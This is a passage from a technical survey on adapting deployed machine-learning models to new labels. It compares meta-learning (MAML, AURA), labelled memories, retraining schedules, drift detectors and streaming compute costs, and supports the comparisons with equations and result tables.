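Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which learns the parameters from which adaptation starts. The update itself is an ordinary gradient step. If $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters and $L$ for its loss on the labels revealed so far, the inner step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

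The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction.

The outer training happens before deployment. It uses many tasks, each a small problem of its own, such as telling five handwritten characters apart. It looks for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest total loss after the inner step:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

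For each task, training uses a few labelled examples for the inner step and computes the outer loss on different examples from the same task. Initial parameters that only let the network memorise the first few examples would therefore give a high outer loss.

An example with one parameter and two tasks shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Let $L_A = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_B = 2(\theta-1)^2$, with inner step size $\alpha = 0.2$. Ordinary training on both tasks minimises $L_A + L_B$, which gives $\theta = 0.8$. After one inner step on each task from there, the total loss is 0.208. MAML minimises the total loss after the inner step, which gives $\theta = 0.2$ and a loss of 0.064. Task B's loss is steeper, so one step covers four fifths of the distance to its minimum, compared with one fifth for task A. Starting closer to A therefore gives a lower total loss after the step. Before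 any step, however, the total loss is 1.30 at $\theta = 0.2$ and 0.40 at $\theta = 0.8$, so a starting point chosen for fast adaptation can be a poor model until the first labels arrive.

The outer training is expensive because $\theta$ affects the final loss in two ways. It is the starting point, and it also determines the gradient used in the inner step. By the chain rule, the outer gradient for one task is

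$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta'_i)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of parameters. Software can multiply by this matrix without writing it out, but that takes another backward pass through the network. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving the second derivatives out. This made the network computation about 33% faster and barely changed accuracy on MiniImagenet, a standard image test (48.1% against 48.7% with one example per class). In the two-task case, the shortcut settles at $\theta = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.100 after the step, which is still less than half the loss from ordinary training.

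Streaming also adds computation to the outer training. If the system updates after every label, the outer training has to run all those updates on each example stream and, to follow the objective exactly, trace the effect of $\theta$ through each one.

MAML did well on the small problems it was designed for. Given one example of each of five new handwritten characters, it classified 98.7% of further images correctly, compared with 98.4% for a memory-based network, although the two results came from different splits of the data. In another experiment, the tasks were sine waves of varying height and phase. Even when all the labelled points lay in one half of the range, the adapted network could work out the curve in the other half, where a memory would have had no nearby examples to use.

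### Rei's method: one vector per sequence

MAML can change every parameter. Rei (2015), in *Online Representation Learning in Recurrent Neural Language Models*, changed only one short vector, $d$, which represents the current sentence. Leaving out a device that Rei used to save computation, the probability of word $y$ becomes

$$r_{ty} \propto \exp(\beta_y \cdot h_t + u_y \cdot d)$$

where $u_y$ is another list of numbers that the network learns for each word. When the true word $y_t$ arrives, a gradient step gives

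$$d \leftarrow d + \eta\Big(u_{y_t} - \sum_y r_{ty}\, u_y\Big)$$

The vector $d$ moves towards the list for the true word and away from the average of the lists for the words the model predicted. Everything else stays fixed, and $d$ returns to a learned starting value at the start of each sentence. The same updates run during training, but without an outer objective like MAML's, so training still takes little compute.

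On shuffled sentences from Wikipedia, a vector of 20 numbers cut perplexity from 102.5 to 94.4. Adding 20 units to the network's main layers instead of using the vector cut perplexity only to 97.8 and needed more computation per word.

The formula also shows the method's limits. The term $u_y \cdot d$ doesn't depend on $h_t$, so at any moment it raises or lowers a label's score by the same amount for every input. This suits label shift, but it can't represent that someone goes to a café in the morning and a gym in the evening. With 20 numbers for thousands of venues, it is also hard to raise one venue's score without raising others with similar lists.

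### AURA: tracking a compact state

AURA, from September 2026, adapts more than Rei's method but keeps the part that it has to estimate small. As *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* describes it, the system tracks a state $z$ of a few hundred numbers, and a learned map turns $z$ into a full set of adapted parameters. The simplest map is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Az$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the original parameters, and each column of $A$ is a direction in which changing them proved useful during training. In the image experiments, $\theta_0$ consisted of the final layer's parameters and some of the parameters that rescale signals inside the network.

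The system treats $z$ as a moving target that it can observe only through the labels. It tracks the target with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for following things like aircraft from noisy readings. The filter keeps an estimate $\hat z$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how uncertain the estimate is. Before each label, it predicts where the state has gone:

$$\hat z^- = F\hat z, \qquad \Sigma^- = F\Sigma F^\top + Q$$

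$F$ describes how the state tends to move, and $Q$ adds uncertainty for movements that $F$ doesn't capture. When the label arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

$$K = \Sigma^- H^\top (H\Sigma^- H^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad \hat z = \hat z^- + K(e_y - p), \qquad \Sigma = \Sigma^- - KH\Sigma^-$$

The vector $e_y$ has a 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, so $e_y - p$ is the error. $H$ measures how the probabilities respond to small changes in $z$, and $R$ is the expected noise in the labels.

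Suppose the state is a single number, $H = 0.2$, $R = 0.1$, and the classifier assigned the true label a probability of 0.3, so the error is 0.7. If the uncertainty $\Sigma^-$ is 1, then $K = 1.43$ and the estimate moves by 1.0. If $\Sigma^-$ is 0.1, the estimate moves by only 0.13. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would move the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

A filter of this kind over all the parameters is rarely practical. The final layer alone of one network in the image tests has about 100,000 parameters, so $\Sigma$ would have about 10 billion entries. With a state of 500 numbers, $\Sigma$ has 250,000 entries.

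Offline training on labelled streams can produce $F$, $Q$, $R$ and the map. At each step of a stream, training updates the filter on one example and measures the updated model's loss on the others. MAML works the same way, but with a gradient step instead of a filter correction.

The image tests used small photographs with artificial noise and blur, in a mixture that drifted over 1,000 steps. Each step had 100 images, 15 of them with labels that the supervised methods could use. These are the error rates:

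| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.8% | 37.4% |
| Gradient descent on each label | 22.4% | 33.2% |
| Kalman filter on the final layer | 27.0% | 32.4% |
| LoRA (updates restricted to a small set of directions) | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| ROID (unlabelled images only) | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| AURA, linear map | 14.3% | 26.7% |
| AURA, nonlinear map | 9.8% | 23.0% |

With three runs per method, the difference between LoRA and the linear version of AURA is within the noise. The nonlinear version is clearly better than both, but the offline streams contained the same types of corruption as the test, and gradient descent and the plain Kalman filter had no such preparation.

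The other main test used a neural radio receiver that separates the signals of three transmitters while the radio channel changes from frame to frame. Transmitters regularly send known symbols, called pilots, which provide true labels without extra labelling work. With six pilots in every frame, AURA got 0.07% of bits wrong, against 1.11% for a Kalman-type filter on the receiver's own parameters. With pilots in only one frame out of five, AURA got 4.5% wrong and the filter 22.0%. When there are no labels, AURA can skip the correction step and rely on its predictions, but these get worse the longer it goes without correction.

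AURA also recovered from abrupt shifts, although its offline streams had only gradual ones. After sudden changes to five other corruptions, such as fog and pixelation, the linear version's error averaged 46.0%. It fell to 27.7% after 10 updates and to 19.4% after 40 updates, or 600 labels. The nonlinear version's error fell from 42.4% to 17.7%. The test included no other method, so it doesn't show whether AURA recovers faster than plain gradient descent.

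### The direct comparison with a labelled memory

The AURA experiments include neither MAML nor a labelled memory. Shankar and Sarawagi compared their Labeled Memory Network with MAML and Rei's method on five sequence datasets. Three contain location check-ins (Brightkite, and Foursquare in New York and Tokyo), Geolife contains GPS tracks at roughly one-minute intervals, and Yoochoose contains clicks in an online shop.

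The scores are mean reciprocal ranks. The system scores 1 for an input if it ranks the correct label first, 0.5 if second, and 0.1 if tenth.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Rei | MAML | Memory with learned keys | Labeled memory, constant weight | Labeled memory, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightkite | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| New York | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
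| Tokyo | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Geolife | 0.84 | 0.83 | – | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Yoochoose | 0.24 | 0.23 | – | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The labelled memory did best on all three check-in datasets, but MAML achieved 82% of the memory's improvement on Brightkite, 75% in Tokyo and 54% in New York. Rei's method achieved much less, as expected, because it can only shift scores by the same amount for every input.

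On the other two datasets, adaptation made almost no difference. The fixed model already ranked the right place near the top on Geolife, and a shop visit of 13 clicks leaves little time to learn. On Geolife, the constant weight did have a lower log loss (1.05) than the trained combiner (1.08) and the unadapted model (1.13), but that test had only 20 sequences.

The handwriting test, on a mixture of familiar and new characters, had a larger gap:

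| Method | All characters | New | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 45% | 0% | 63% |
| MAML | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Labeled Memory Network | 86% | 71% | 92% |

A 30-point overall difference is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 short sequences. But the rise from 63% to 92% on familiar characters may partly result from how the test was scored. The test scored only the second appearance of each character, so the correct answer was always one of the few labels the sequence had already revealed, and a combiner trained on such sequences can learn to favour those labels.

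MAML seems to have particular trouble with large numbers of labels. In a further test with about 4,000 new characters to choose from, its accuracy was 44.2% after one example of each and 47.3% after three, while a Labeled Memory Network with two cells per label went from 52.6% to 64.1%. Shankar and Sarawagi suggest that a final layer with 4,000 new classes needs many more gradient steps than MAML takes, whereas a memory needs none.

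They also compared their design with an earlier memory network that replaces old entries without regard to label. With two cells per label, their design scored about four points higher. With five, the advantage was only 0.2 to 1.6 points, so organising memory by label matters mainly when memory is scarce.

The design also outperformed other memories in language modelling, but those experiments didn't involve meta-learned updates. With 100 memory cells, perplexity on the small Wikipedia dataset was 77.6, against 81.6 for the neural cache. With 2,000 cells on another dataset, it was 91.1, against 99.9 for the cache and 120.9 for the model alone. The cache figures come from published results.

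### How much the comparison establishes

All of these MAML results come from one group's 2017 implementation, and that group was proposing the rival method. On the sequence tasks, MAML and Rei's method adapted a recurrent network with only 50 units, while the labelled memory used a different type of recurrent network. Shankar and Sarawagi don't report variation between runs and say little about how they tuned MAML's step sizes, to which such methods can be sensitive. The Brightkite gap, 0.47 against 0.51, could easily depend on such implementation choices, but the New York gap is harder to explain this way.

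MAML's results for Geolife and Yoochoose are blank because its training did not finish in a reasonable time. Geolife's sequences average 8,000 steps, and Yoochoose has 450,000 training sequences. The blanks are good evidence that training MAML took a lot of computation, but they don't show how accurate it would have been. Since the labelled memory barely improved on the fixed model on these datasets, MAML might have been just as accurate as the memory.

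A more serious problem is that the fixed model was very weak on some of the check-in data. If the reported log losses use natural logarithms, as neural network software normally does, its score of 10.7 on Brightkite was worse than the 10.0 it would have got by spreading the probability evenly over all 22,811 places. In New York it scored 8.95, slightly better than the 9.03 for an even spread. The model ranked places better than chance, but its probabilities were close to useless. This may be because the training data were sparse, with about seven check-ins per venue in New York.

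A system that starts from such a model can improve a great deal just by tracking where a user has already been. The paper doesn't report the obvious baseline, which is to count each user's past places and predict the most frequent ones without a neural network. The results therefore show that a labelled memory learns a user's habits faster than MAML did, but not that it does so better than a simple count.

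### Later comparisons

Later work on online meta-learning mostly tested it against other ways of training a network. Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, point out that MAML doesn't fit a continuing stream, because it has separate phases for training and use and assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution. Their method, follow the meta leader, keeps improving the starting point. After each task, it looks for the start that would have worked best, after adaptation, on all the tasks so far:

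$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{t} f_k\big(U_k(w)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the starting point, $U_k$ is the adaptation step for task $k$ and $f_k$ is the loss on that task. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the method's total loss exceeds that of the best single starting point chosen in hindsight by an amount that grows logarithmically with the number of tasks. Neural networks don't have such losses, so for them the evidence is experimental. On 56 versions of a digit recognition task, with different colours, sizes and rotations, the method learned later tasks from fewer examples than joint training followed by fine-tuning did.

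The comparison didn't include a labelled memory, but one result is relevant because such a memory relies on a fixed model. With images from 100 classes, adapting every layer worked better than adapting only the last one. The features in that test were learned during the stream itself, and the benefit may be smaller for a large model that already has good features. The method also keeps the data from all past tasks, so its storage keeps growing, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes.

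Ren, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2020), in *Wandering Within a World*, did compare memories with online meta-learning, under a predict-then-learn protocol. Each sequence had 150 handwritten characters from up to 50 classes and moved between five environments with different characters. The system also had to answer "new" when it met a class for the first time. The meta-learning method was OML, which learns features that later online updates can build on without causing forgetting. The results with every label revealed were:

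| Method | Average precision | Accuracy after one example | Accuracy after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OML | 77.4 | 71.0% | 89.1% |
| OML, improved version | 86.9 | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Memory of class averages | 90.5 | 85.7% | 97.0% |
| Class averages plus a network that tracks context | 94.2 | 92.0% | 97.7% |

Average precision is higher when the system's most confident answers are the correct ones. On that measure, even the plain memory beat both versions of OML, which agrees with the 2017 result. But after a single example, the improved OML was nearly three points more accurate than the plain memory. Memory is therefore not always better, and much depends on how well the alternative is engineered. None of these systems started with a trained classifier for a large set of known labels, so the results don't show how a memory and a meta-learned update compare when both begin from a strong fixed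 model.

### When deployment differs from the example streams

The two approaches overlap because parts of a labelled memory can also be meta-learned. The combiner in a Labeled Memory Network learns from example streams, as MAML's starting point does. The memory that performed best in Ren and colleagues' experiments also learned its features and context network from such sequences. *Lifelong Wandering* (2022) adds an online meta-learning objective to that memory's training.

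The methods differ in how much they depend on this preparation. The constant-weight version of the labelled memory needs only a few tuned constants and achieved about nine tenths of the full version's improvement on each of the three check-in datasets. AURA depends almost entirely on its offline training. In one set of radio tests, its error rate was below 0.1% with that training and between 16% and 19% without it.

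This dependence matters because, as *Fully Online Meta-Learning Without Task Boundaries* (2022) notes, meta-learning assumes that tasks come from a stationary distribution. Two of the AURA tests violated this assumption. When the radio channels came from a different simulator than the offline streams, AURA lost its large lead and did about as well as the best filters on the full parameters. In the image test with unseen types of corruption, AURA's error was 10.0%, compared with 12.3% for a Kalman filter on the final layer and 17.1% without adaptation. Its lead over the Kalman filter fell from 12.7 points with familiar corruptions to 2.3, partly because the new streams were easier.

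Larger differences between tasks cause more trouble. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) describes a test in which a pre-trained system is given both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with no signal when the task changes. The change can be as large as switching from handwritten letters to digits from another dataset. *Expanding continual few-shot learning benchmarks to include recognition of specific instances* (2022) reports that most methods perform badly under these conditions.

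The proposed remedy, Continual-MAML, keeps both the current parameters and the learned starting point. After each label, it checks whether one step from the starting point would fit the new example much better than the current parameters do. If so, it treats the task as changed, updates the starting point with what it has just learned, and adapts again from there. Otherwise, it continues from the current parameters. The starting point can therefore improve during deployment instead of depending only on the example streams.

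Nobody seems to have run the same kind of test on a Labeled Memory Network, whose training and test sequences came from the same sources. However, a constant mixing weight $\theta$ limits how much the memory can increase the log loss. The mixture gives the true label at least $1-\theta$ times the probability that the fixed model gave it, so its log loss on any input is at most $-\ln(1-\theta)$ higher than the fixed model's, or 0.69 higher for a weight of ½. A parameter update has no such limit, since a bad step can push the probability of the true label close to zero.

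An operator could protect a meta-learned update in a similar way by keeping an unchanged copy of the model and mixing the two sets of predictions. The bounds for the Bayesian mixture and Fixed Share still hold when the adapted network takes the place of the memory, but both networks must run on every input. Shankar and Sarawagi mixed their memory's predictions with the fixed model's but had MAML replace the fixed model outright, which may explain some of the gap on familiar characters.

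## How does online adaptation differ from retraining the model?

Retraining changes the network's parameters, as a meta-learned update does, but in a separate job while the current version keeps making predictions. This lets the operator test the result before releasing it, but a new label takes longer to affect any prediction, from minutes to weeks.

### From labels to a new version

Retraining starts with collecting labelled examples, which can be awkward even when the labels are free. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the recommendation system of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A user may buy an item days after seeing it, so the system keeps the details of each request on disk and matches them with the user's action when it arrives.

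The next choice is how far back the training data should go. A short window lets a model adapt faster but makes it less stable and more sensitive to noise, as Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (2018) note in *Generic adaptation strategies for automated machine learning*. Another option is to keep older examples but give them less weight. If every weight shrinks by 1% a day, an example counts half as much after 69 days.

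Retraining can start from scratch or from the old parameters. Starting from scratch discards any errors in the old parameters, but it needs enough data to learn the whole task again. Continuing from the old parameters takes less computation, but the model may forget some of what it learned before. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap continues from existing models, updating them weekly with recently completed experiments to estimate how users respond to different treatments.

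Before release, the operator compares the new version with the current one. The recommendation system in *Trinity* (2026) replaces the current version only if the new one has a higher AUC and its predicted click rates are not noticeably less accurate. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example, such as a clicked item, above a random negative one. Many operators also release in stages, starting with a "canary" that handles a small share of requests.

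### A schedule or an alarm

An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a drift detector to raise an alarm. One widely used detector is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It records a 1 for each wrong prediction and a 0 for each correct one, and keeps a window of recent values. As new values arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at various points and compares their error rates, $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$. In its basic form, it raises an alarm if any split gives

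$$|\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1| > \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two parts, and $n$ is their total. A smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part; otherwise the window keeps growing.

Suppose the error rate jumps from 20% to 35% and $\delta = 0.002$. With 200 predictions on each side of the jump, the threshold is 26 percentage points, so the 15-point increase doesn't set off the alarm. With 1,000 on each side, the threshold is 12 points, and the alarm goes off. A slow rise is harder to detect because the older part of the window already includes some of the increase.

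Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared schedules with alarms on simulated streams of 10,000 examples, where the correct labelling rule changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain a linear classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the classifier stayed fixed in between. These are the average accuracies after the change:

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring changes |
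|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Alarm when recent errors exceed 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did clearly better when there was a single change. With recurring changes, the simple error alarm did better, but that difference could be due to chance.

The error alarm did badly because it often used up its retrainings before the change. This was partly because its 27% threshold was too close to the normal error rate of 23.8%. The policy averaged the error over the last 200 predictions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The threshold was therefore only about one standard error above normal, so random variation would repeatedly push the average over it. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual change, using only 30% of its allowance.

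*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single drift-detection threshold is best for every dataset, model and way of adapting. After an alarm, the paper's method runs three models side by side: one left unchanged, one adapted now, and one adapted a step earlier. It then raises, keeps or lowers the threshold depending on which model does best. In a case study on airline data, the method cut alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%.

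A policy can also learn when to retrain. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested one with delayed labels. The policy outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so its advantage came from better timing rather than more frequent training.

In Dasari's experiments, when the linear classifier also took a gradient step after every label, its accuracy after the change was between 77.1% and 77.4% on the simulated data under every retraining policy, including no retraining. None of the 54 comparisons, which included two real datasets, showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. But labels arrived immediately, and retraining a linear classifier can't improve its features. A deep network might gain more from retraining.

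### What more frequent retraining gains

In *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026) measured each policy's accuracy and the resources it used. They produced covariate shift by grouping similar examples from ordinary datasets and presenting one group after another. The table gives averages over three classification datasets, and its last two columns are for the random forest. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

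| Policy | Random forest | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Updates | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 75.4% | 75.4% | 67.7% | 0 | 0 |
| After every batch | 80.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 11.3 | 12,493 |
| One ADWIN detector | 77.0% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 2.0 | 1,649 |
| One ADWIN detector per group | 78.6% | 77.2% | 71.0% | 2.1 | 3,933 |

Retraining the random forest after every batch made it 3.5 points more accurate than retraining only when a single detector signalled a change, but required processing more than seven times as many examples. Logistic regression did slightly better with one update than with eleven.

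Most of the random forest's gap came from the two smaller datasets, where ADWIN had fewer predictions. On the largest dataset, a set of census records, accuracy was 83.9% with three updates and 84.1% with fourteen.

Retraining after every batch also used up to 1,500 recent examples each time, whereas the single-detector policy used only the latest batch, at most 1,000. Some of the gain may come from the larger window rather than more frequent retraining. The policy with a detector for each group also trained on the previous batch, which complicates comparisons with it too.

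Two other policies gave each detector its own set of features. They matched the single detector's accuracy for almost every model, which makes sense because all their detectors received the same stream of errors.

### Speed, testing and reversal

A labelled memory and retraining have almost opposite strengths:

| | Labelled memory | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a new label counts | One input, with a synchronous update | Minutes to weeks |
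| Computing cost | A small write per label and a search per input | A separate training job, with no added work per prediction |
| Testing before release | Possible for the update rule, but not for every state it will reach | Possible for each version |
| Reversal | Delete entries or set the mixing weight to zero | Restore the previous version |
| Feature vectors | Unchanged | Can improve |

A slower online method can be more accurate than a faster one. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) presents a system that predicts users' ratings and can use a new rating within 2.5 milliseconds. Two other online methods took 200 and 730 milliseconds, but the 200-millisecond method ended with a slightly lower error than the paper's system (0.809 against 0.818).

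Testing also has a drawback, because the old model keeps making mistakes while a better one waits. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a cautious policy that retrains only when a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has measurably fallen. If there is an alarm but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts a person. Each new version has to pass a two-stage canary test, and if it fails, the old version is restored.

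Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for a retraining was only as large as that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary test improved the score on 11 of 13 streams. Within a limited range of higher penalties, the cautious policy beat scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four streams.

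The canary test should be most useful when a faulty data feed looks like drift, since retraining would then fit the model to the fault. But even on the stream designed to test this, the cautious policy scored lower than policies that simply retrained. The score counts every mistake equally, so an operator who mainly fears a rare, disastrous release has more reason to test than these results suggest.

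### How fast deployed models go out of date

Advertising and recommendation systems provide most of the evidence from real deployments, because clicks supply labels quickly and in huge numbers. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), an early example, reported that training daily instead of weekly reduced normalised entropy by about 1%. Normalised entropy is the model's log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the average click rate, so lower is better.

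Monolith tested shorter intervals. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of public data on advertising clicks, from the company Criteo, then continued training on the next two days and released the new parameters at different intervals:

| Release interval | AUC with continued training | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

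Most of the gain came from continuing to train at all. Shortening the interval from five hours to one hour added 0.12 points, and shortening it further to 30 minutes added only 0.02.

In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training reportedly improved AUC over batch training by 14–18% on each of seven days, far more than in the offline test. The paper does not give the batch model's retraining interval, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fresher data.

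Newer research from ByteDance and Hong Kong Baptist University suggests that models go out of date much faster. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that received no updates with one updated every ten minutes. Over an hour, the model without updates had an AUC 2.24% lower on Criteo's data, 1.29% lower on ByteDance's own data and 0.19% lower on a third dataset.

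The Criteo loss is several times larger than Monolith's on the same public dataset, possibly because the starting models differed. Yu and colleagues began each run from a "Day-1" checkpoint, while Monolith's model had already trained on five days of data. A model with less training benefits more from any extra examples, old or new. A test of freshness alone would have to compare recent examples with an equal number of older ones.

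*X-split Argus* (2026) reports a slower decline in an advertising system that handles about 100,000 requests per second. The new model's advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day between its latest training data and its use. The decline over a single day is too small to distinguish from noise, but the trend was roughly linear over gaps of up to four days. In response, the operators began fine-tuning the model daily on the last three days of data, though a click still takes one to two days to affect the parameters.

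The model's record of each user's recent behaviour stayed up to date throughout that test, so fresh information about users did not fully make up for older parameters. A fixed model paired with a memory of labelled examples could have the same limitation, although the tested system fed user histories into a network instead of mixing predictions from stored labels.

### Clinical prediction models

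A hospital model that predicts a patient's risk of death can also go out of date, for example when treatment improves. Labels arrive slowly, and a bad update can harm patients, so hospitals often prefer small corrections that are easy to check. Many of these corrections have the form

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the old model's probability and $p'$ the corrected one. Suppose that better treatment has halved the odds of death for every patient. Setting $b = 1$ and $a = -\ln 2$ corrects this, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%. But this formula can't fix a change in how one particular risk factor relates to death, because it never changes the order in which the model ranks patients. That requires refitting the model.

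Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A Nonparametric Updating Method to Correct Clinical Prediction Model Drift*, developed a test for choosing the simplest adequate update. In simulations, the test generally led to changing only $a$ when death rates had changed, and to refitting when the relation between risk factors and outcomes had changed. These updates were calibrated at least as well as more complex ones. On real hospital admissions, however, small samples sometimes led to an update that later proved too simple.

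In the United States, significant changes to an AI medical device normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further submission.

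The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The guidance covers automatic updates and changes that differ between hospitals, so a plan could in principle include a labelled memory. But retraining fits the rules more easily, because the manufacturer can run the promised tests on each version before releasing it. If the memory changes after every label, the manufacturer would have to justify limits on what the updates can do and monitor the results.

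### Combining a memory with retraining

An operator can respond to new labels between releases by using a memory or updating a small part of the network, and then include those labels in the next retraining. In Facebook's 2014 system, decision trees produced features for a logistic regression. The trees could be retrained every day or so while the logistic regression learned almost continuously. Monolith similarly releases updated vectors for users and items every minute, but updates the rest of the network only once a day.

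Yu and colleagues update their model at three levels. The machines that serve predictions make small local updates every few minutes, receive a full set of parameters from the training cluster every hour, and switch to a completely retrained model after days or weeks. In their two-hour test, the advantage of local updates over ordinary ones began to shrink after about 45 minutes, as errors accumulated, and grew again after the hourly parameter replacement.

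Each retraining requires a decision about the feature vectors stored in a labelled memory, because the new network may represent the same inputs differently. Suppose the old network represents an input as $(1, 0)$, and the new network differs only in that its two features have swapped places, along with the corresponding weights in the final layer. The new network makes the same predictions but represents the input as $(0, 1)$. The cosine between the new vector and the stored one is 0 instead of 1, so the input no longer matches its own entry in the memory.

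Training from scratch can rearrange features much more thoroughly than this. Fine-tuning usually changes them less, but the stored vectors still become less accurate with each release. If retraining has changed the layers that produce the feature vectors, the operator should therefore do the following when releasing the new version:

1. Clear the old vectors from the memory.
2. Take the inputs whose labels arrived too late for the new training set, run them through the new network, and store the resulting vectors with their labels.
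3. Retune the mixing weight, because the new model already knows much of what the old memory supplied.

Without the second step, the system would temporarily lose its most recent labels, which would be one to two days of data in a system like X-split Argus. The step requires the original inputs, which a Labeled Memory Network does not store.

If retraining changes only the final layer, the stored vectors remain valid and the operator can keep the memory. However, the older examples in the memory are now also in the training data, so they count twice. The operator can remove them from the memory or reduce the mixing weight.

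X-split Argus recomputes its stored user vectors daily, but only for users with new activity. The network that produces these vectors is also fine-tuned daily, so someone who returns after a week away may have vectors from a version of the network that is several releases old.

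## What does it take to keep pace with the stream?

A new label can affect the very next prediction only if three things happen before the next input arrives: the system makes its current prediction, the true label comes in, and the update finishes. If these take $p$, $\ell$ and $u$ seconds, and inputs arrive every $\tau$ seconds, a synchronous update requires

$$p + \ell + u \le \tau$$

With 100 milliseconds between inputs, a 10-millisecond prediction and a label that comes 30 milliseconds later, the update has 60 milliseconds left.

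Slow updates and late labels cause different problems. If each update takes 300 milliseconds in this example, three labels arrive while the system processes one, so the backlog grows until the system has to skip some labels. Late labels don't create a backlog or make updates less frequent, but every update uses old examples. Faster hardware reduces $p$ and $u$ but not $\ell$.

### What each operation costs

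ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with feature vectors of 2,048 numbers. Figures from Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, imply that it needs about 8.2 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. With 712 possible labels, the other costs are roughly as follows:

| Operation | Arithmetic operations per input |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 8.2 billion |
| Adding a feature vector to one memory cell | 4,000 |
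| Comparing the input with 1,000 cells | 4 million |
| Gradient step on the last layer | 3 million |
| Gradient step on all layers | 25 billion |
| The same, with one replayed example | 49 billion |

A full gradient step takes about three times as much computation as a prediction, because the backward pass through the network takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Some methods, such as MAML, also need a lot of computation before deployment, but that doesn't use the time between inputs.

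These counts understate the time it takes to search a very large memory, because the processor has to fetch entries scattered across storage. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) used an approximate search that compares each input with a few hundred stored vectors instead of tens of millions. With 40 million entries, the memory added 5 to 8 milliseconds per input, compared with about 10 for the ResNet-50 prediction. They project that the system could handle 30 video frames per second for 71 years, but by then it would hold about 67 billion vectors, about 1,700 times as many as they tested.

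Updating only the last layer takes little compute and can also be the safest gradient step. When Huzaifa and colleagues had only one labelled image to learn from, this gave the most stable results, while updating deeper layers often increased the error.

### When updates are slower than the stream

In most experiments, the stream pauses until the system has finished learning. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, proposed a test in which the stream keeps running. They assume that simple replay, which trains on each new batch together with a random batch of stored examples, is just fast enough to keep up. A method that needs $k$ times as much computation updates only every $k$-th step. It doesn't train on the batches in between, but still predicts their labels using the model from its last completed update.

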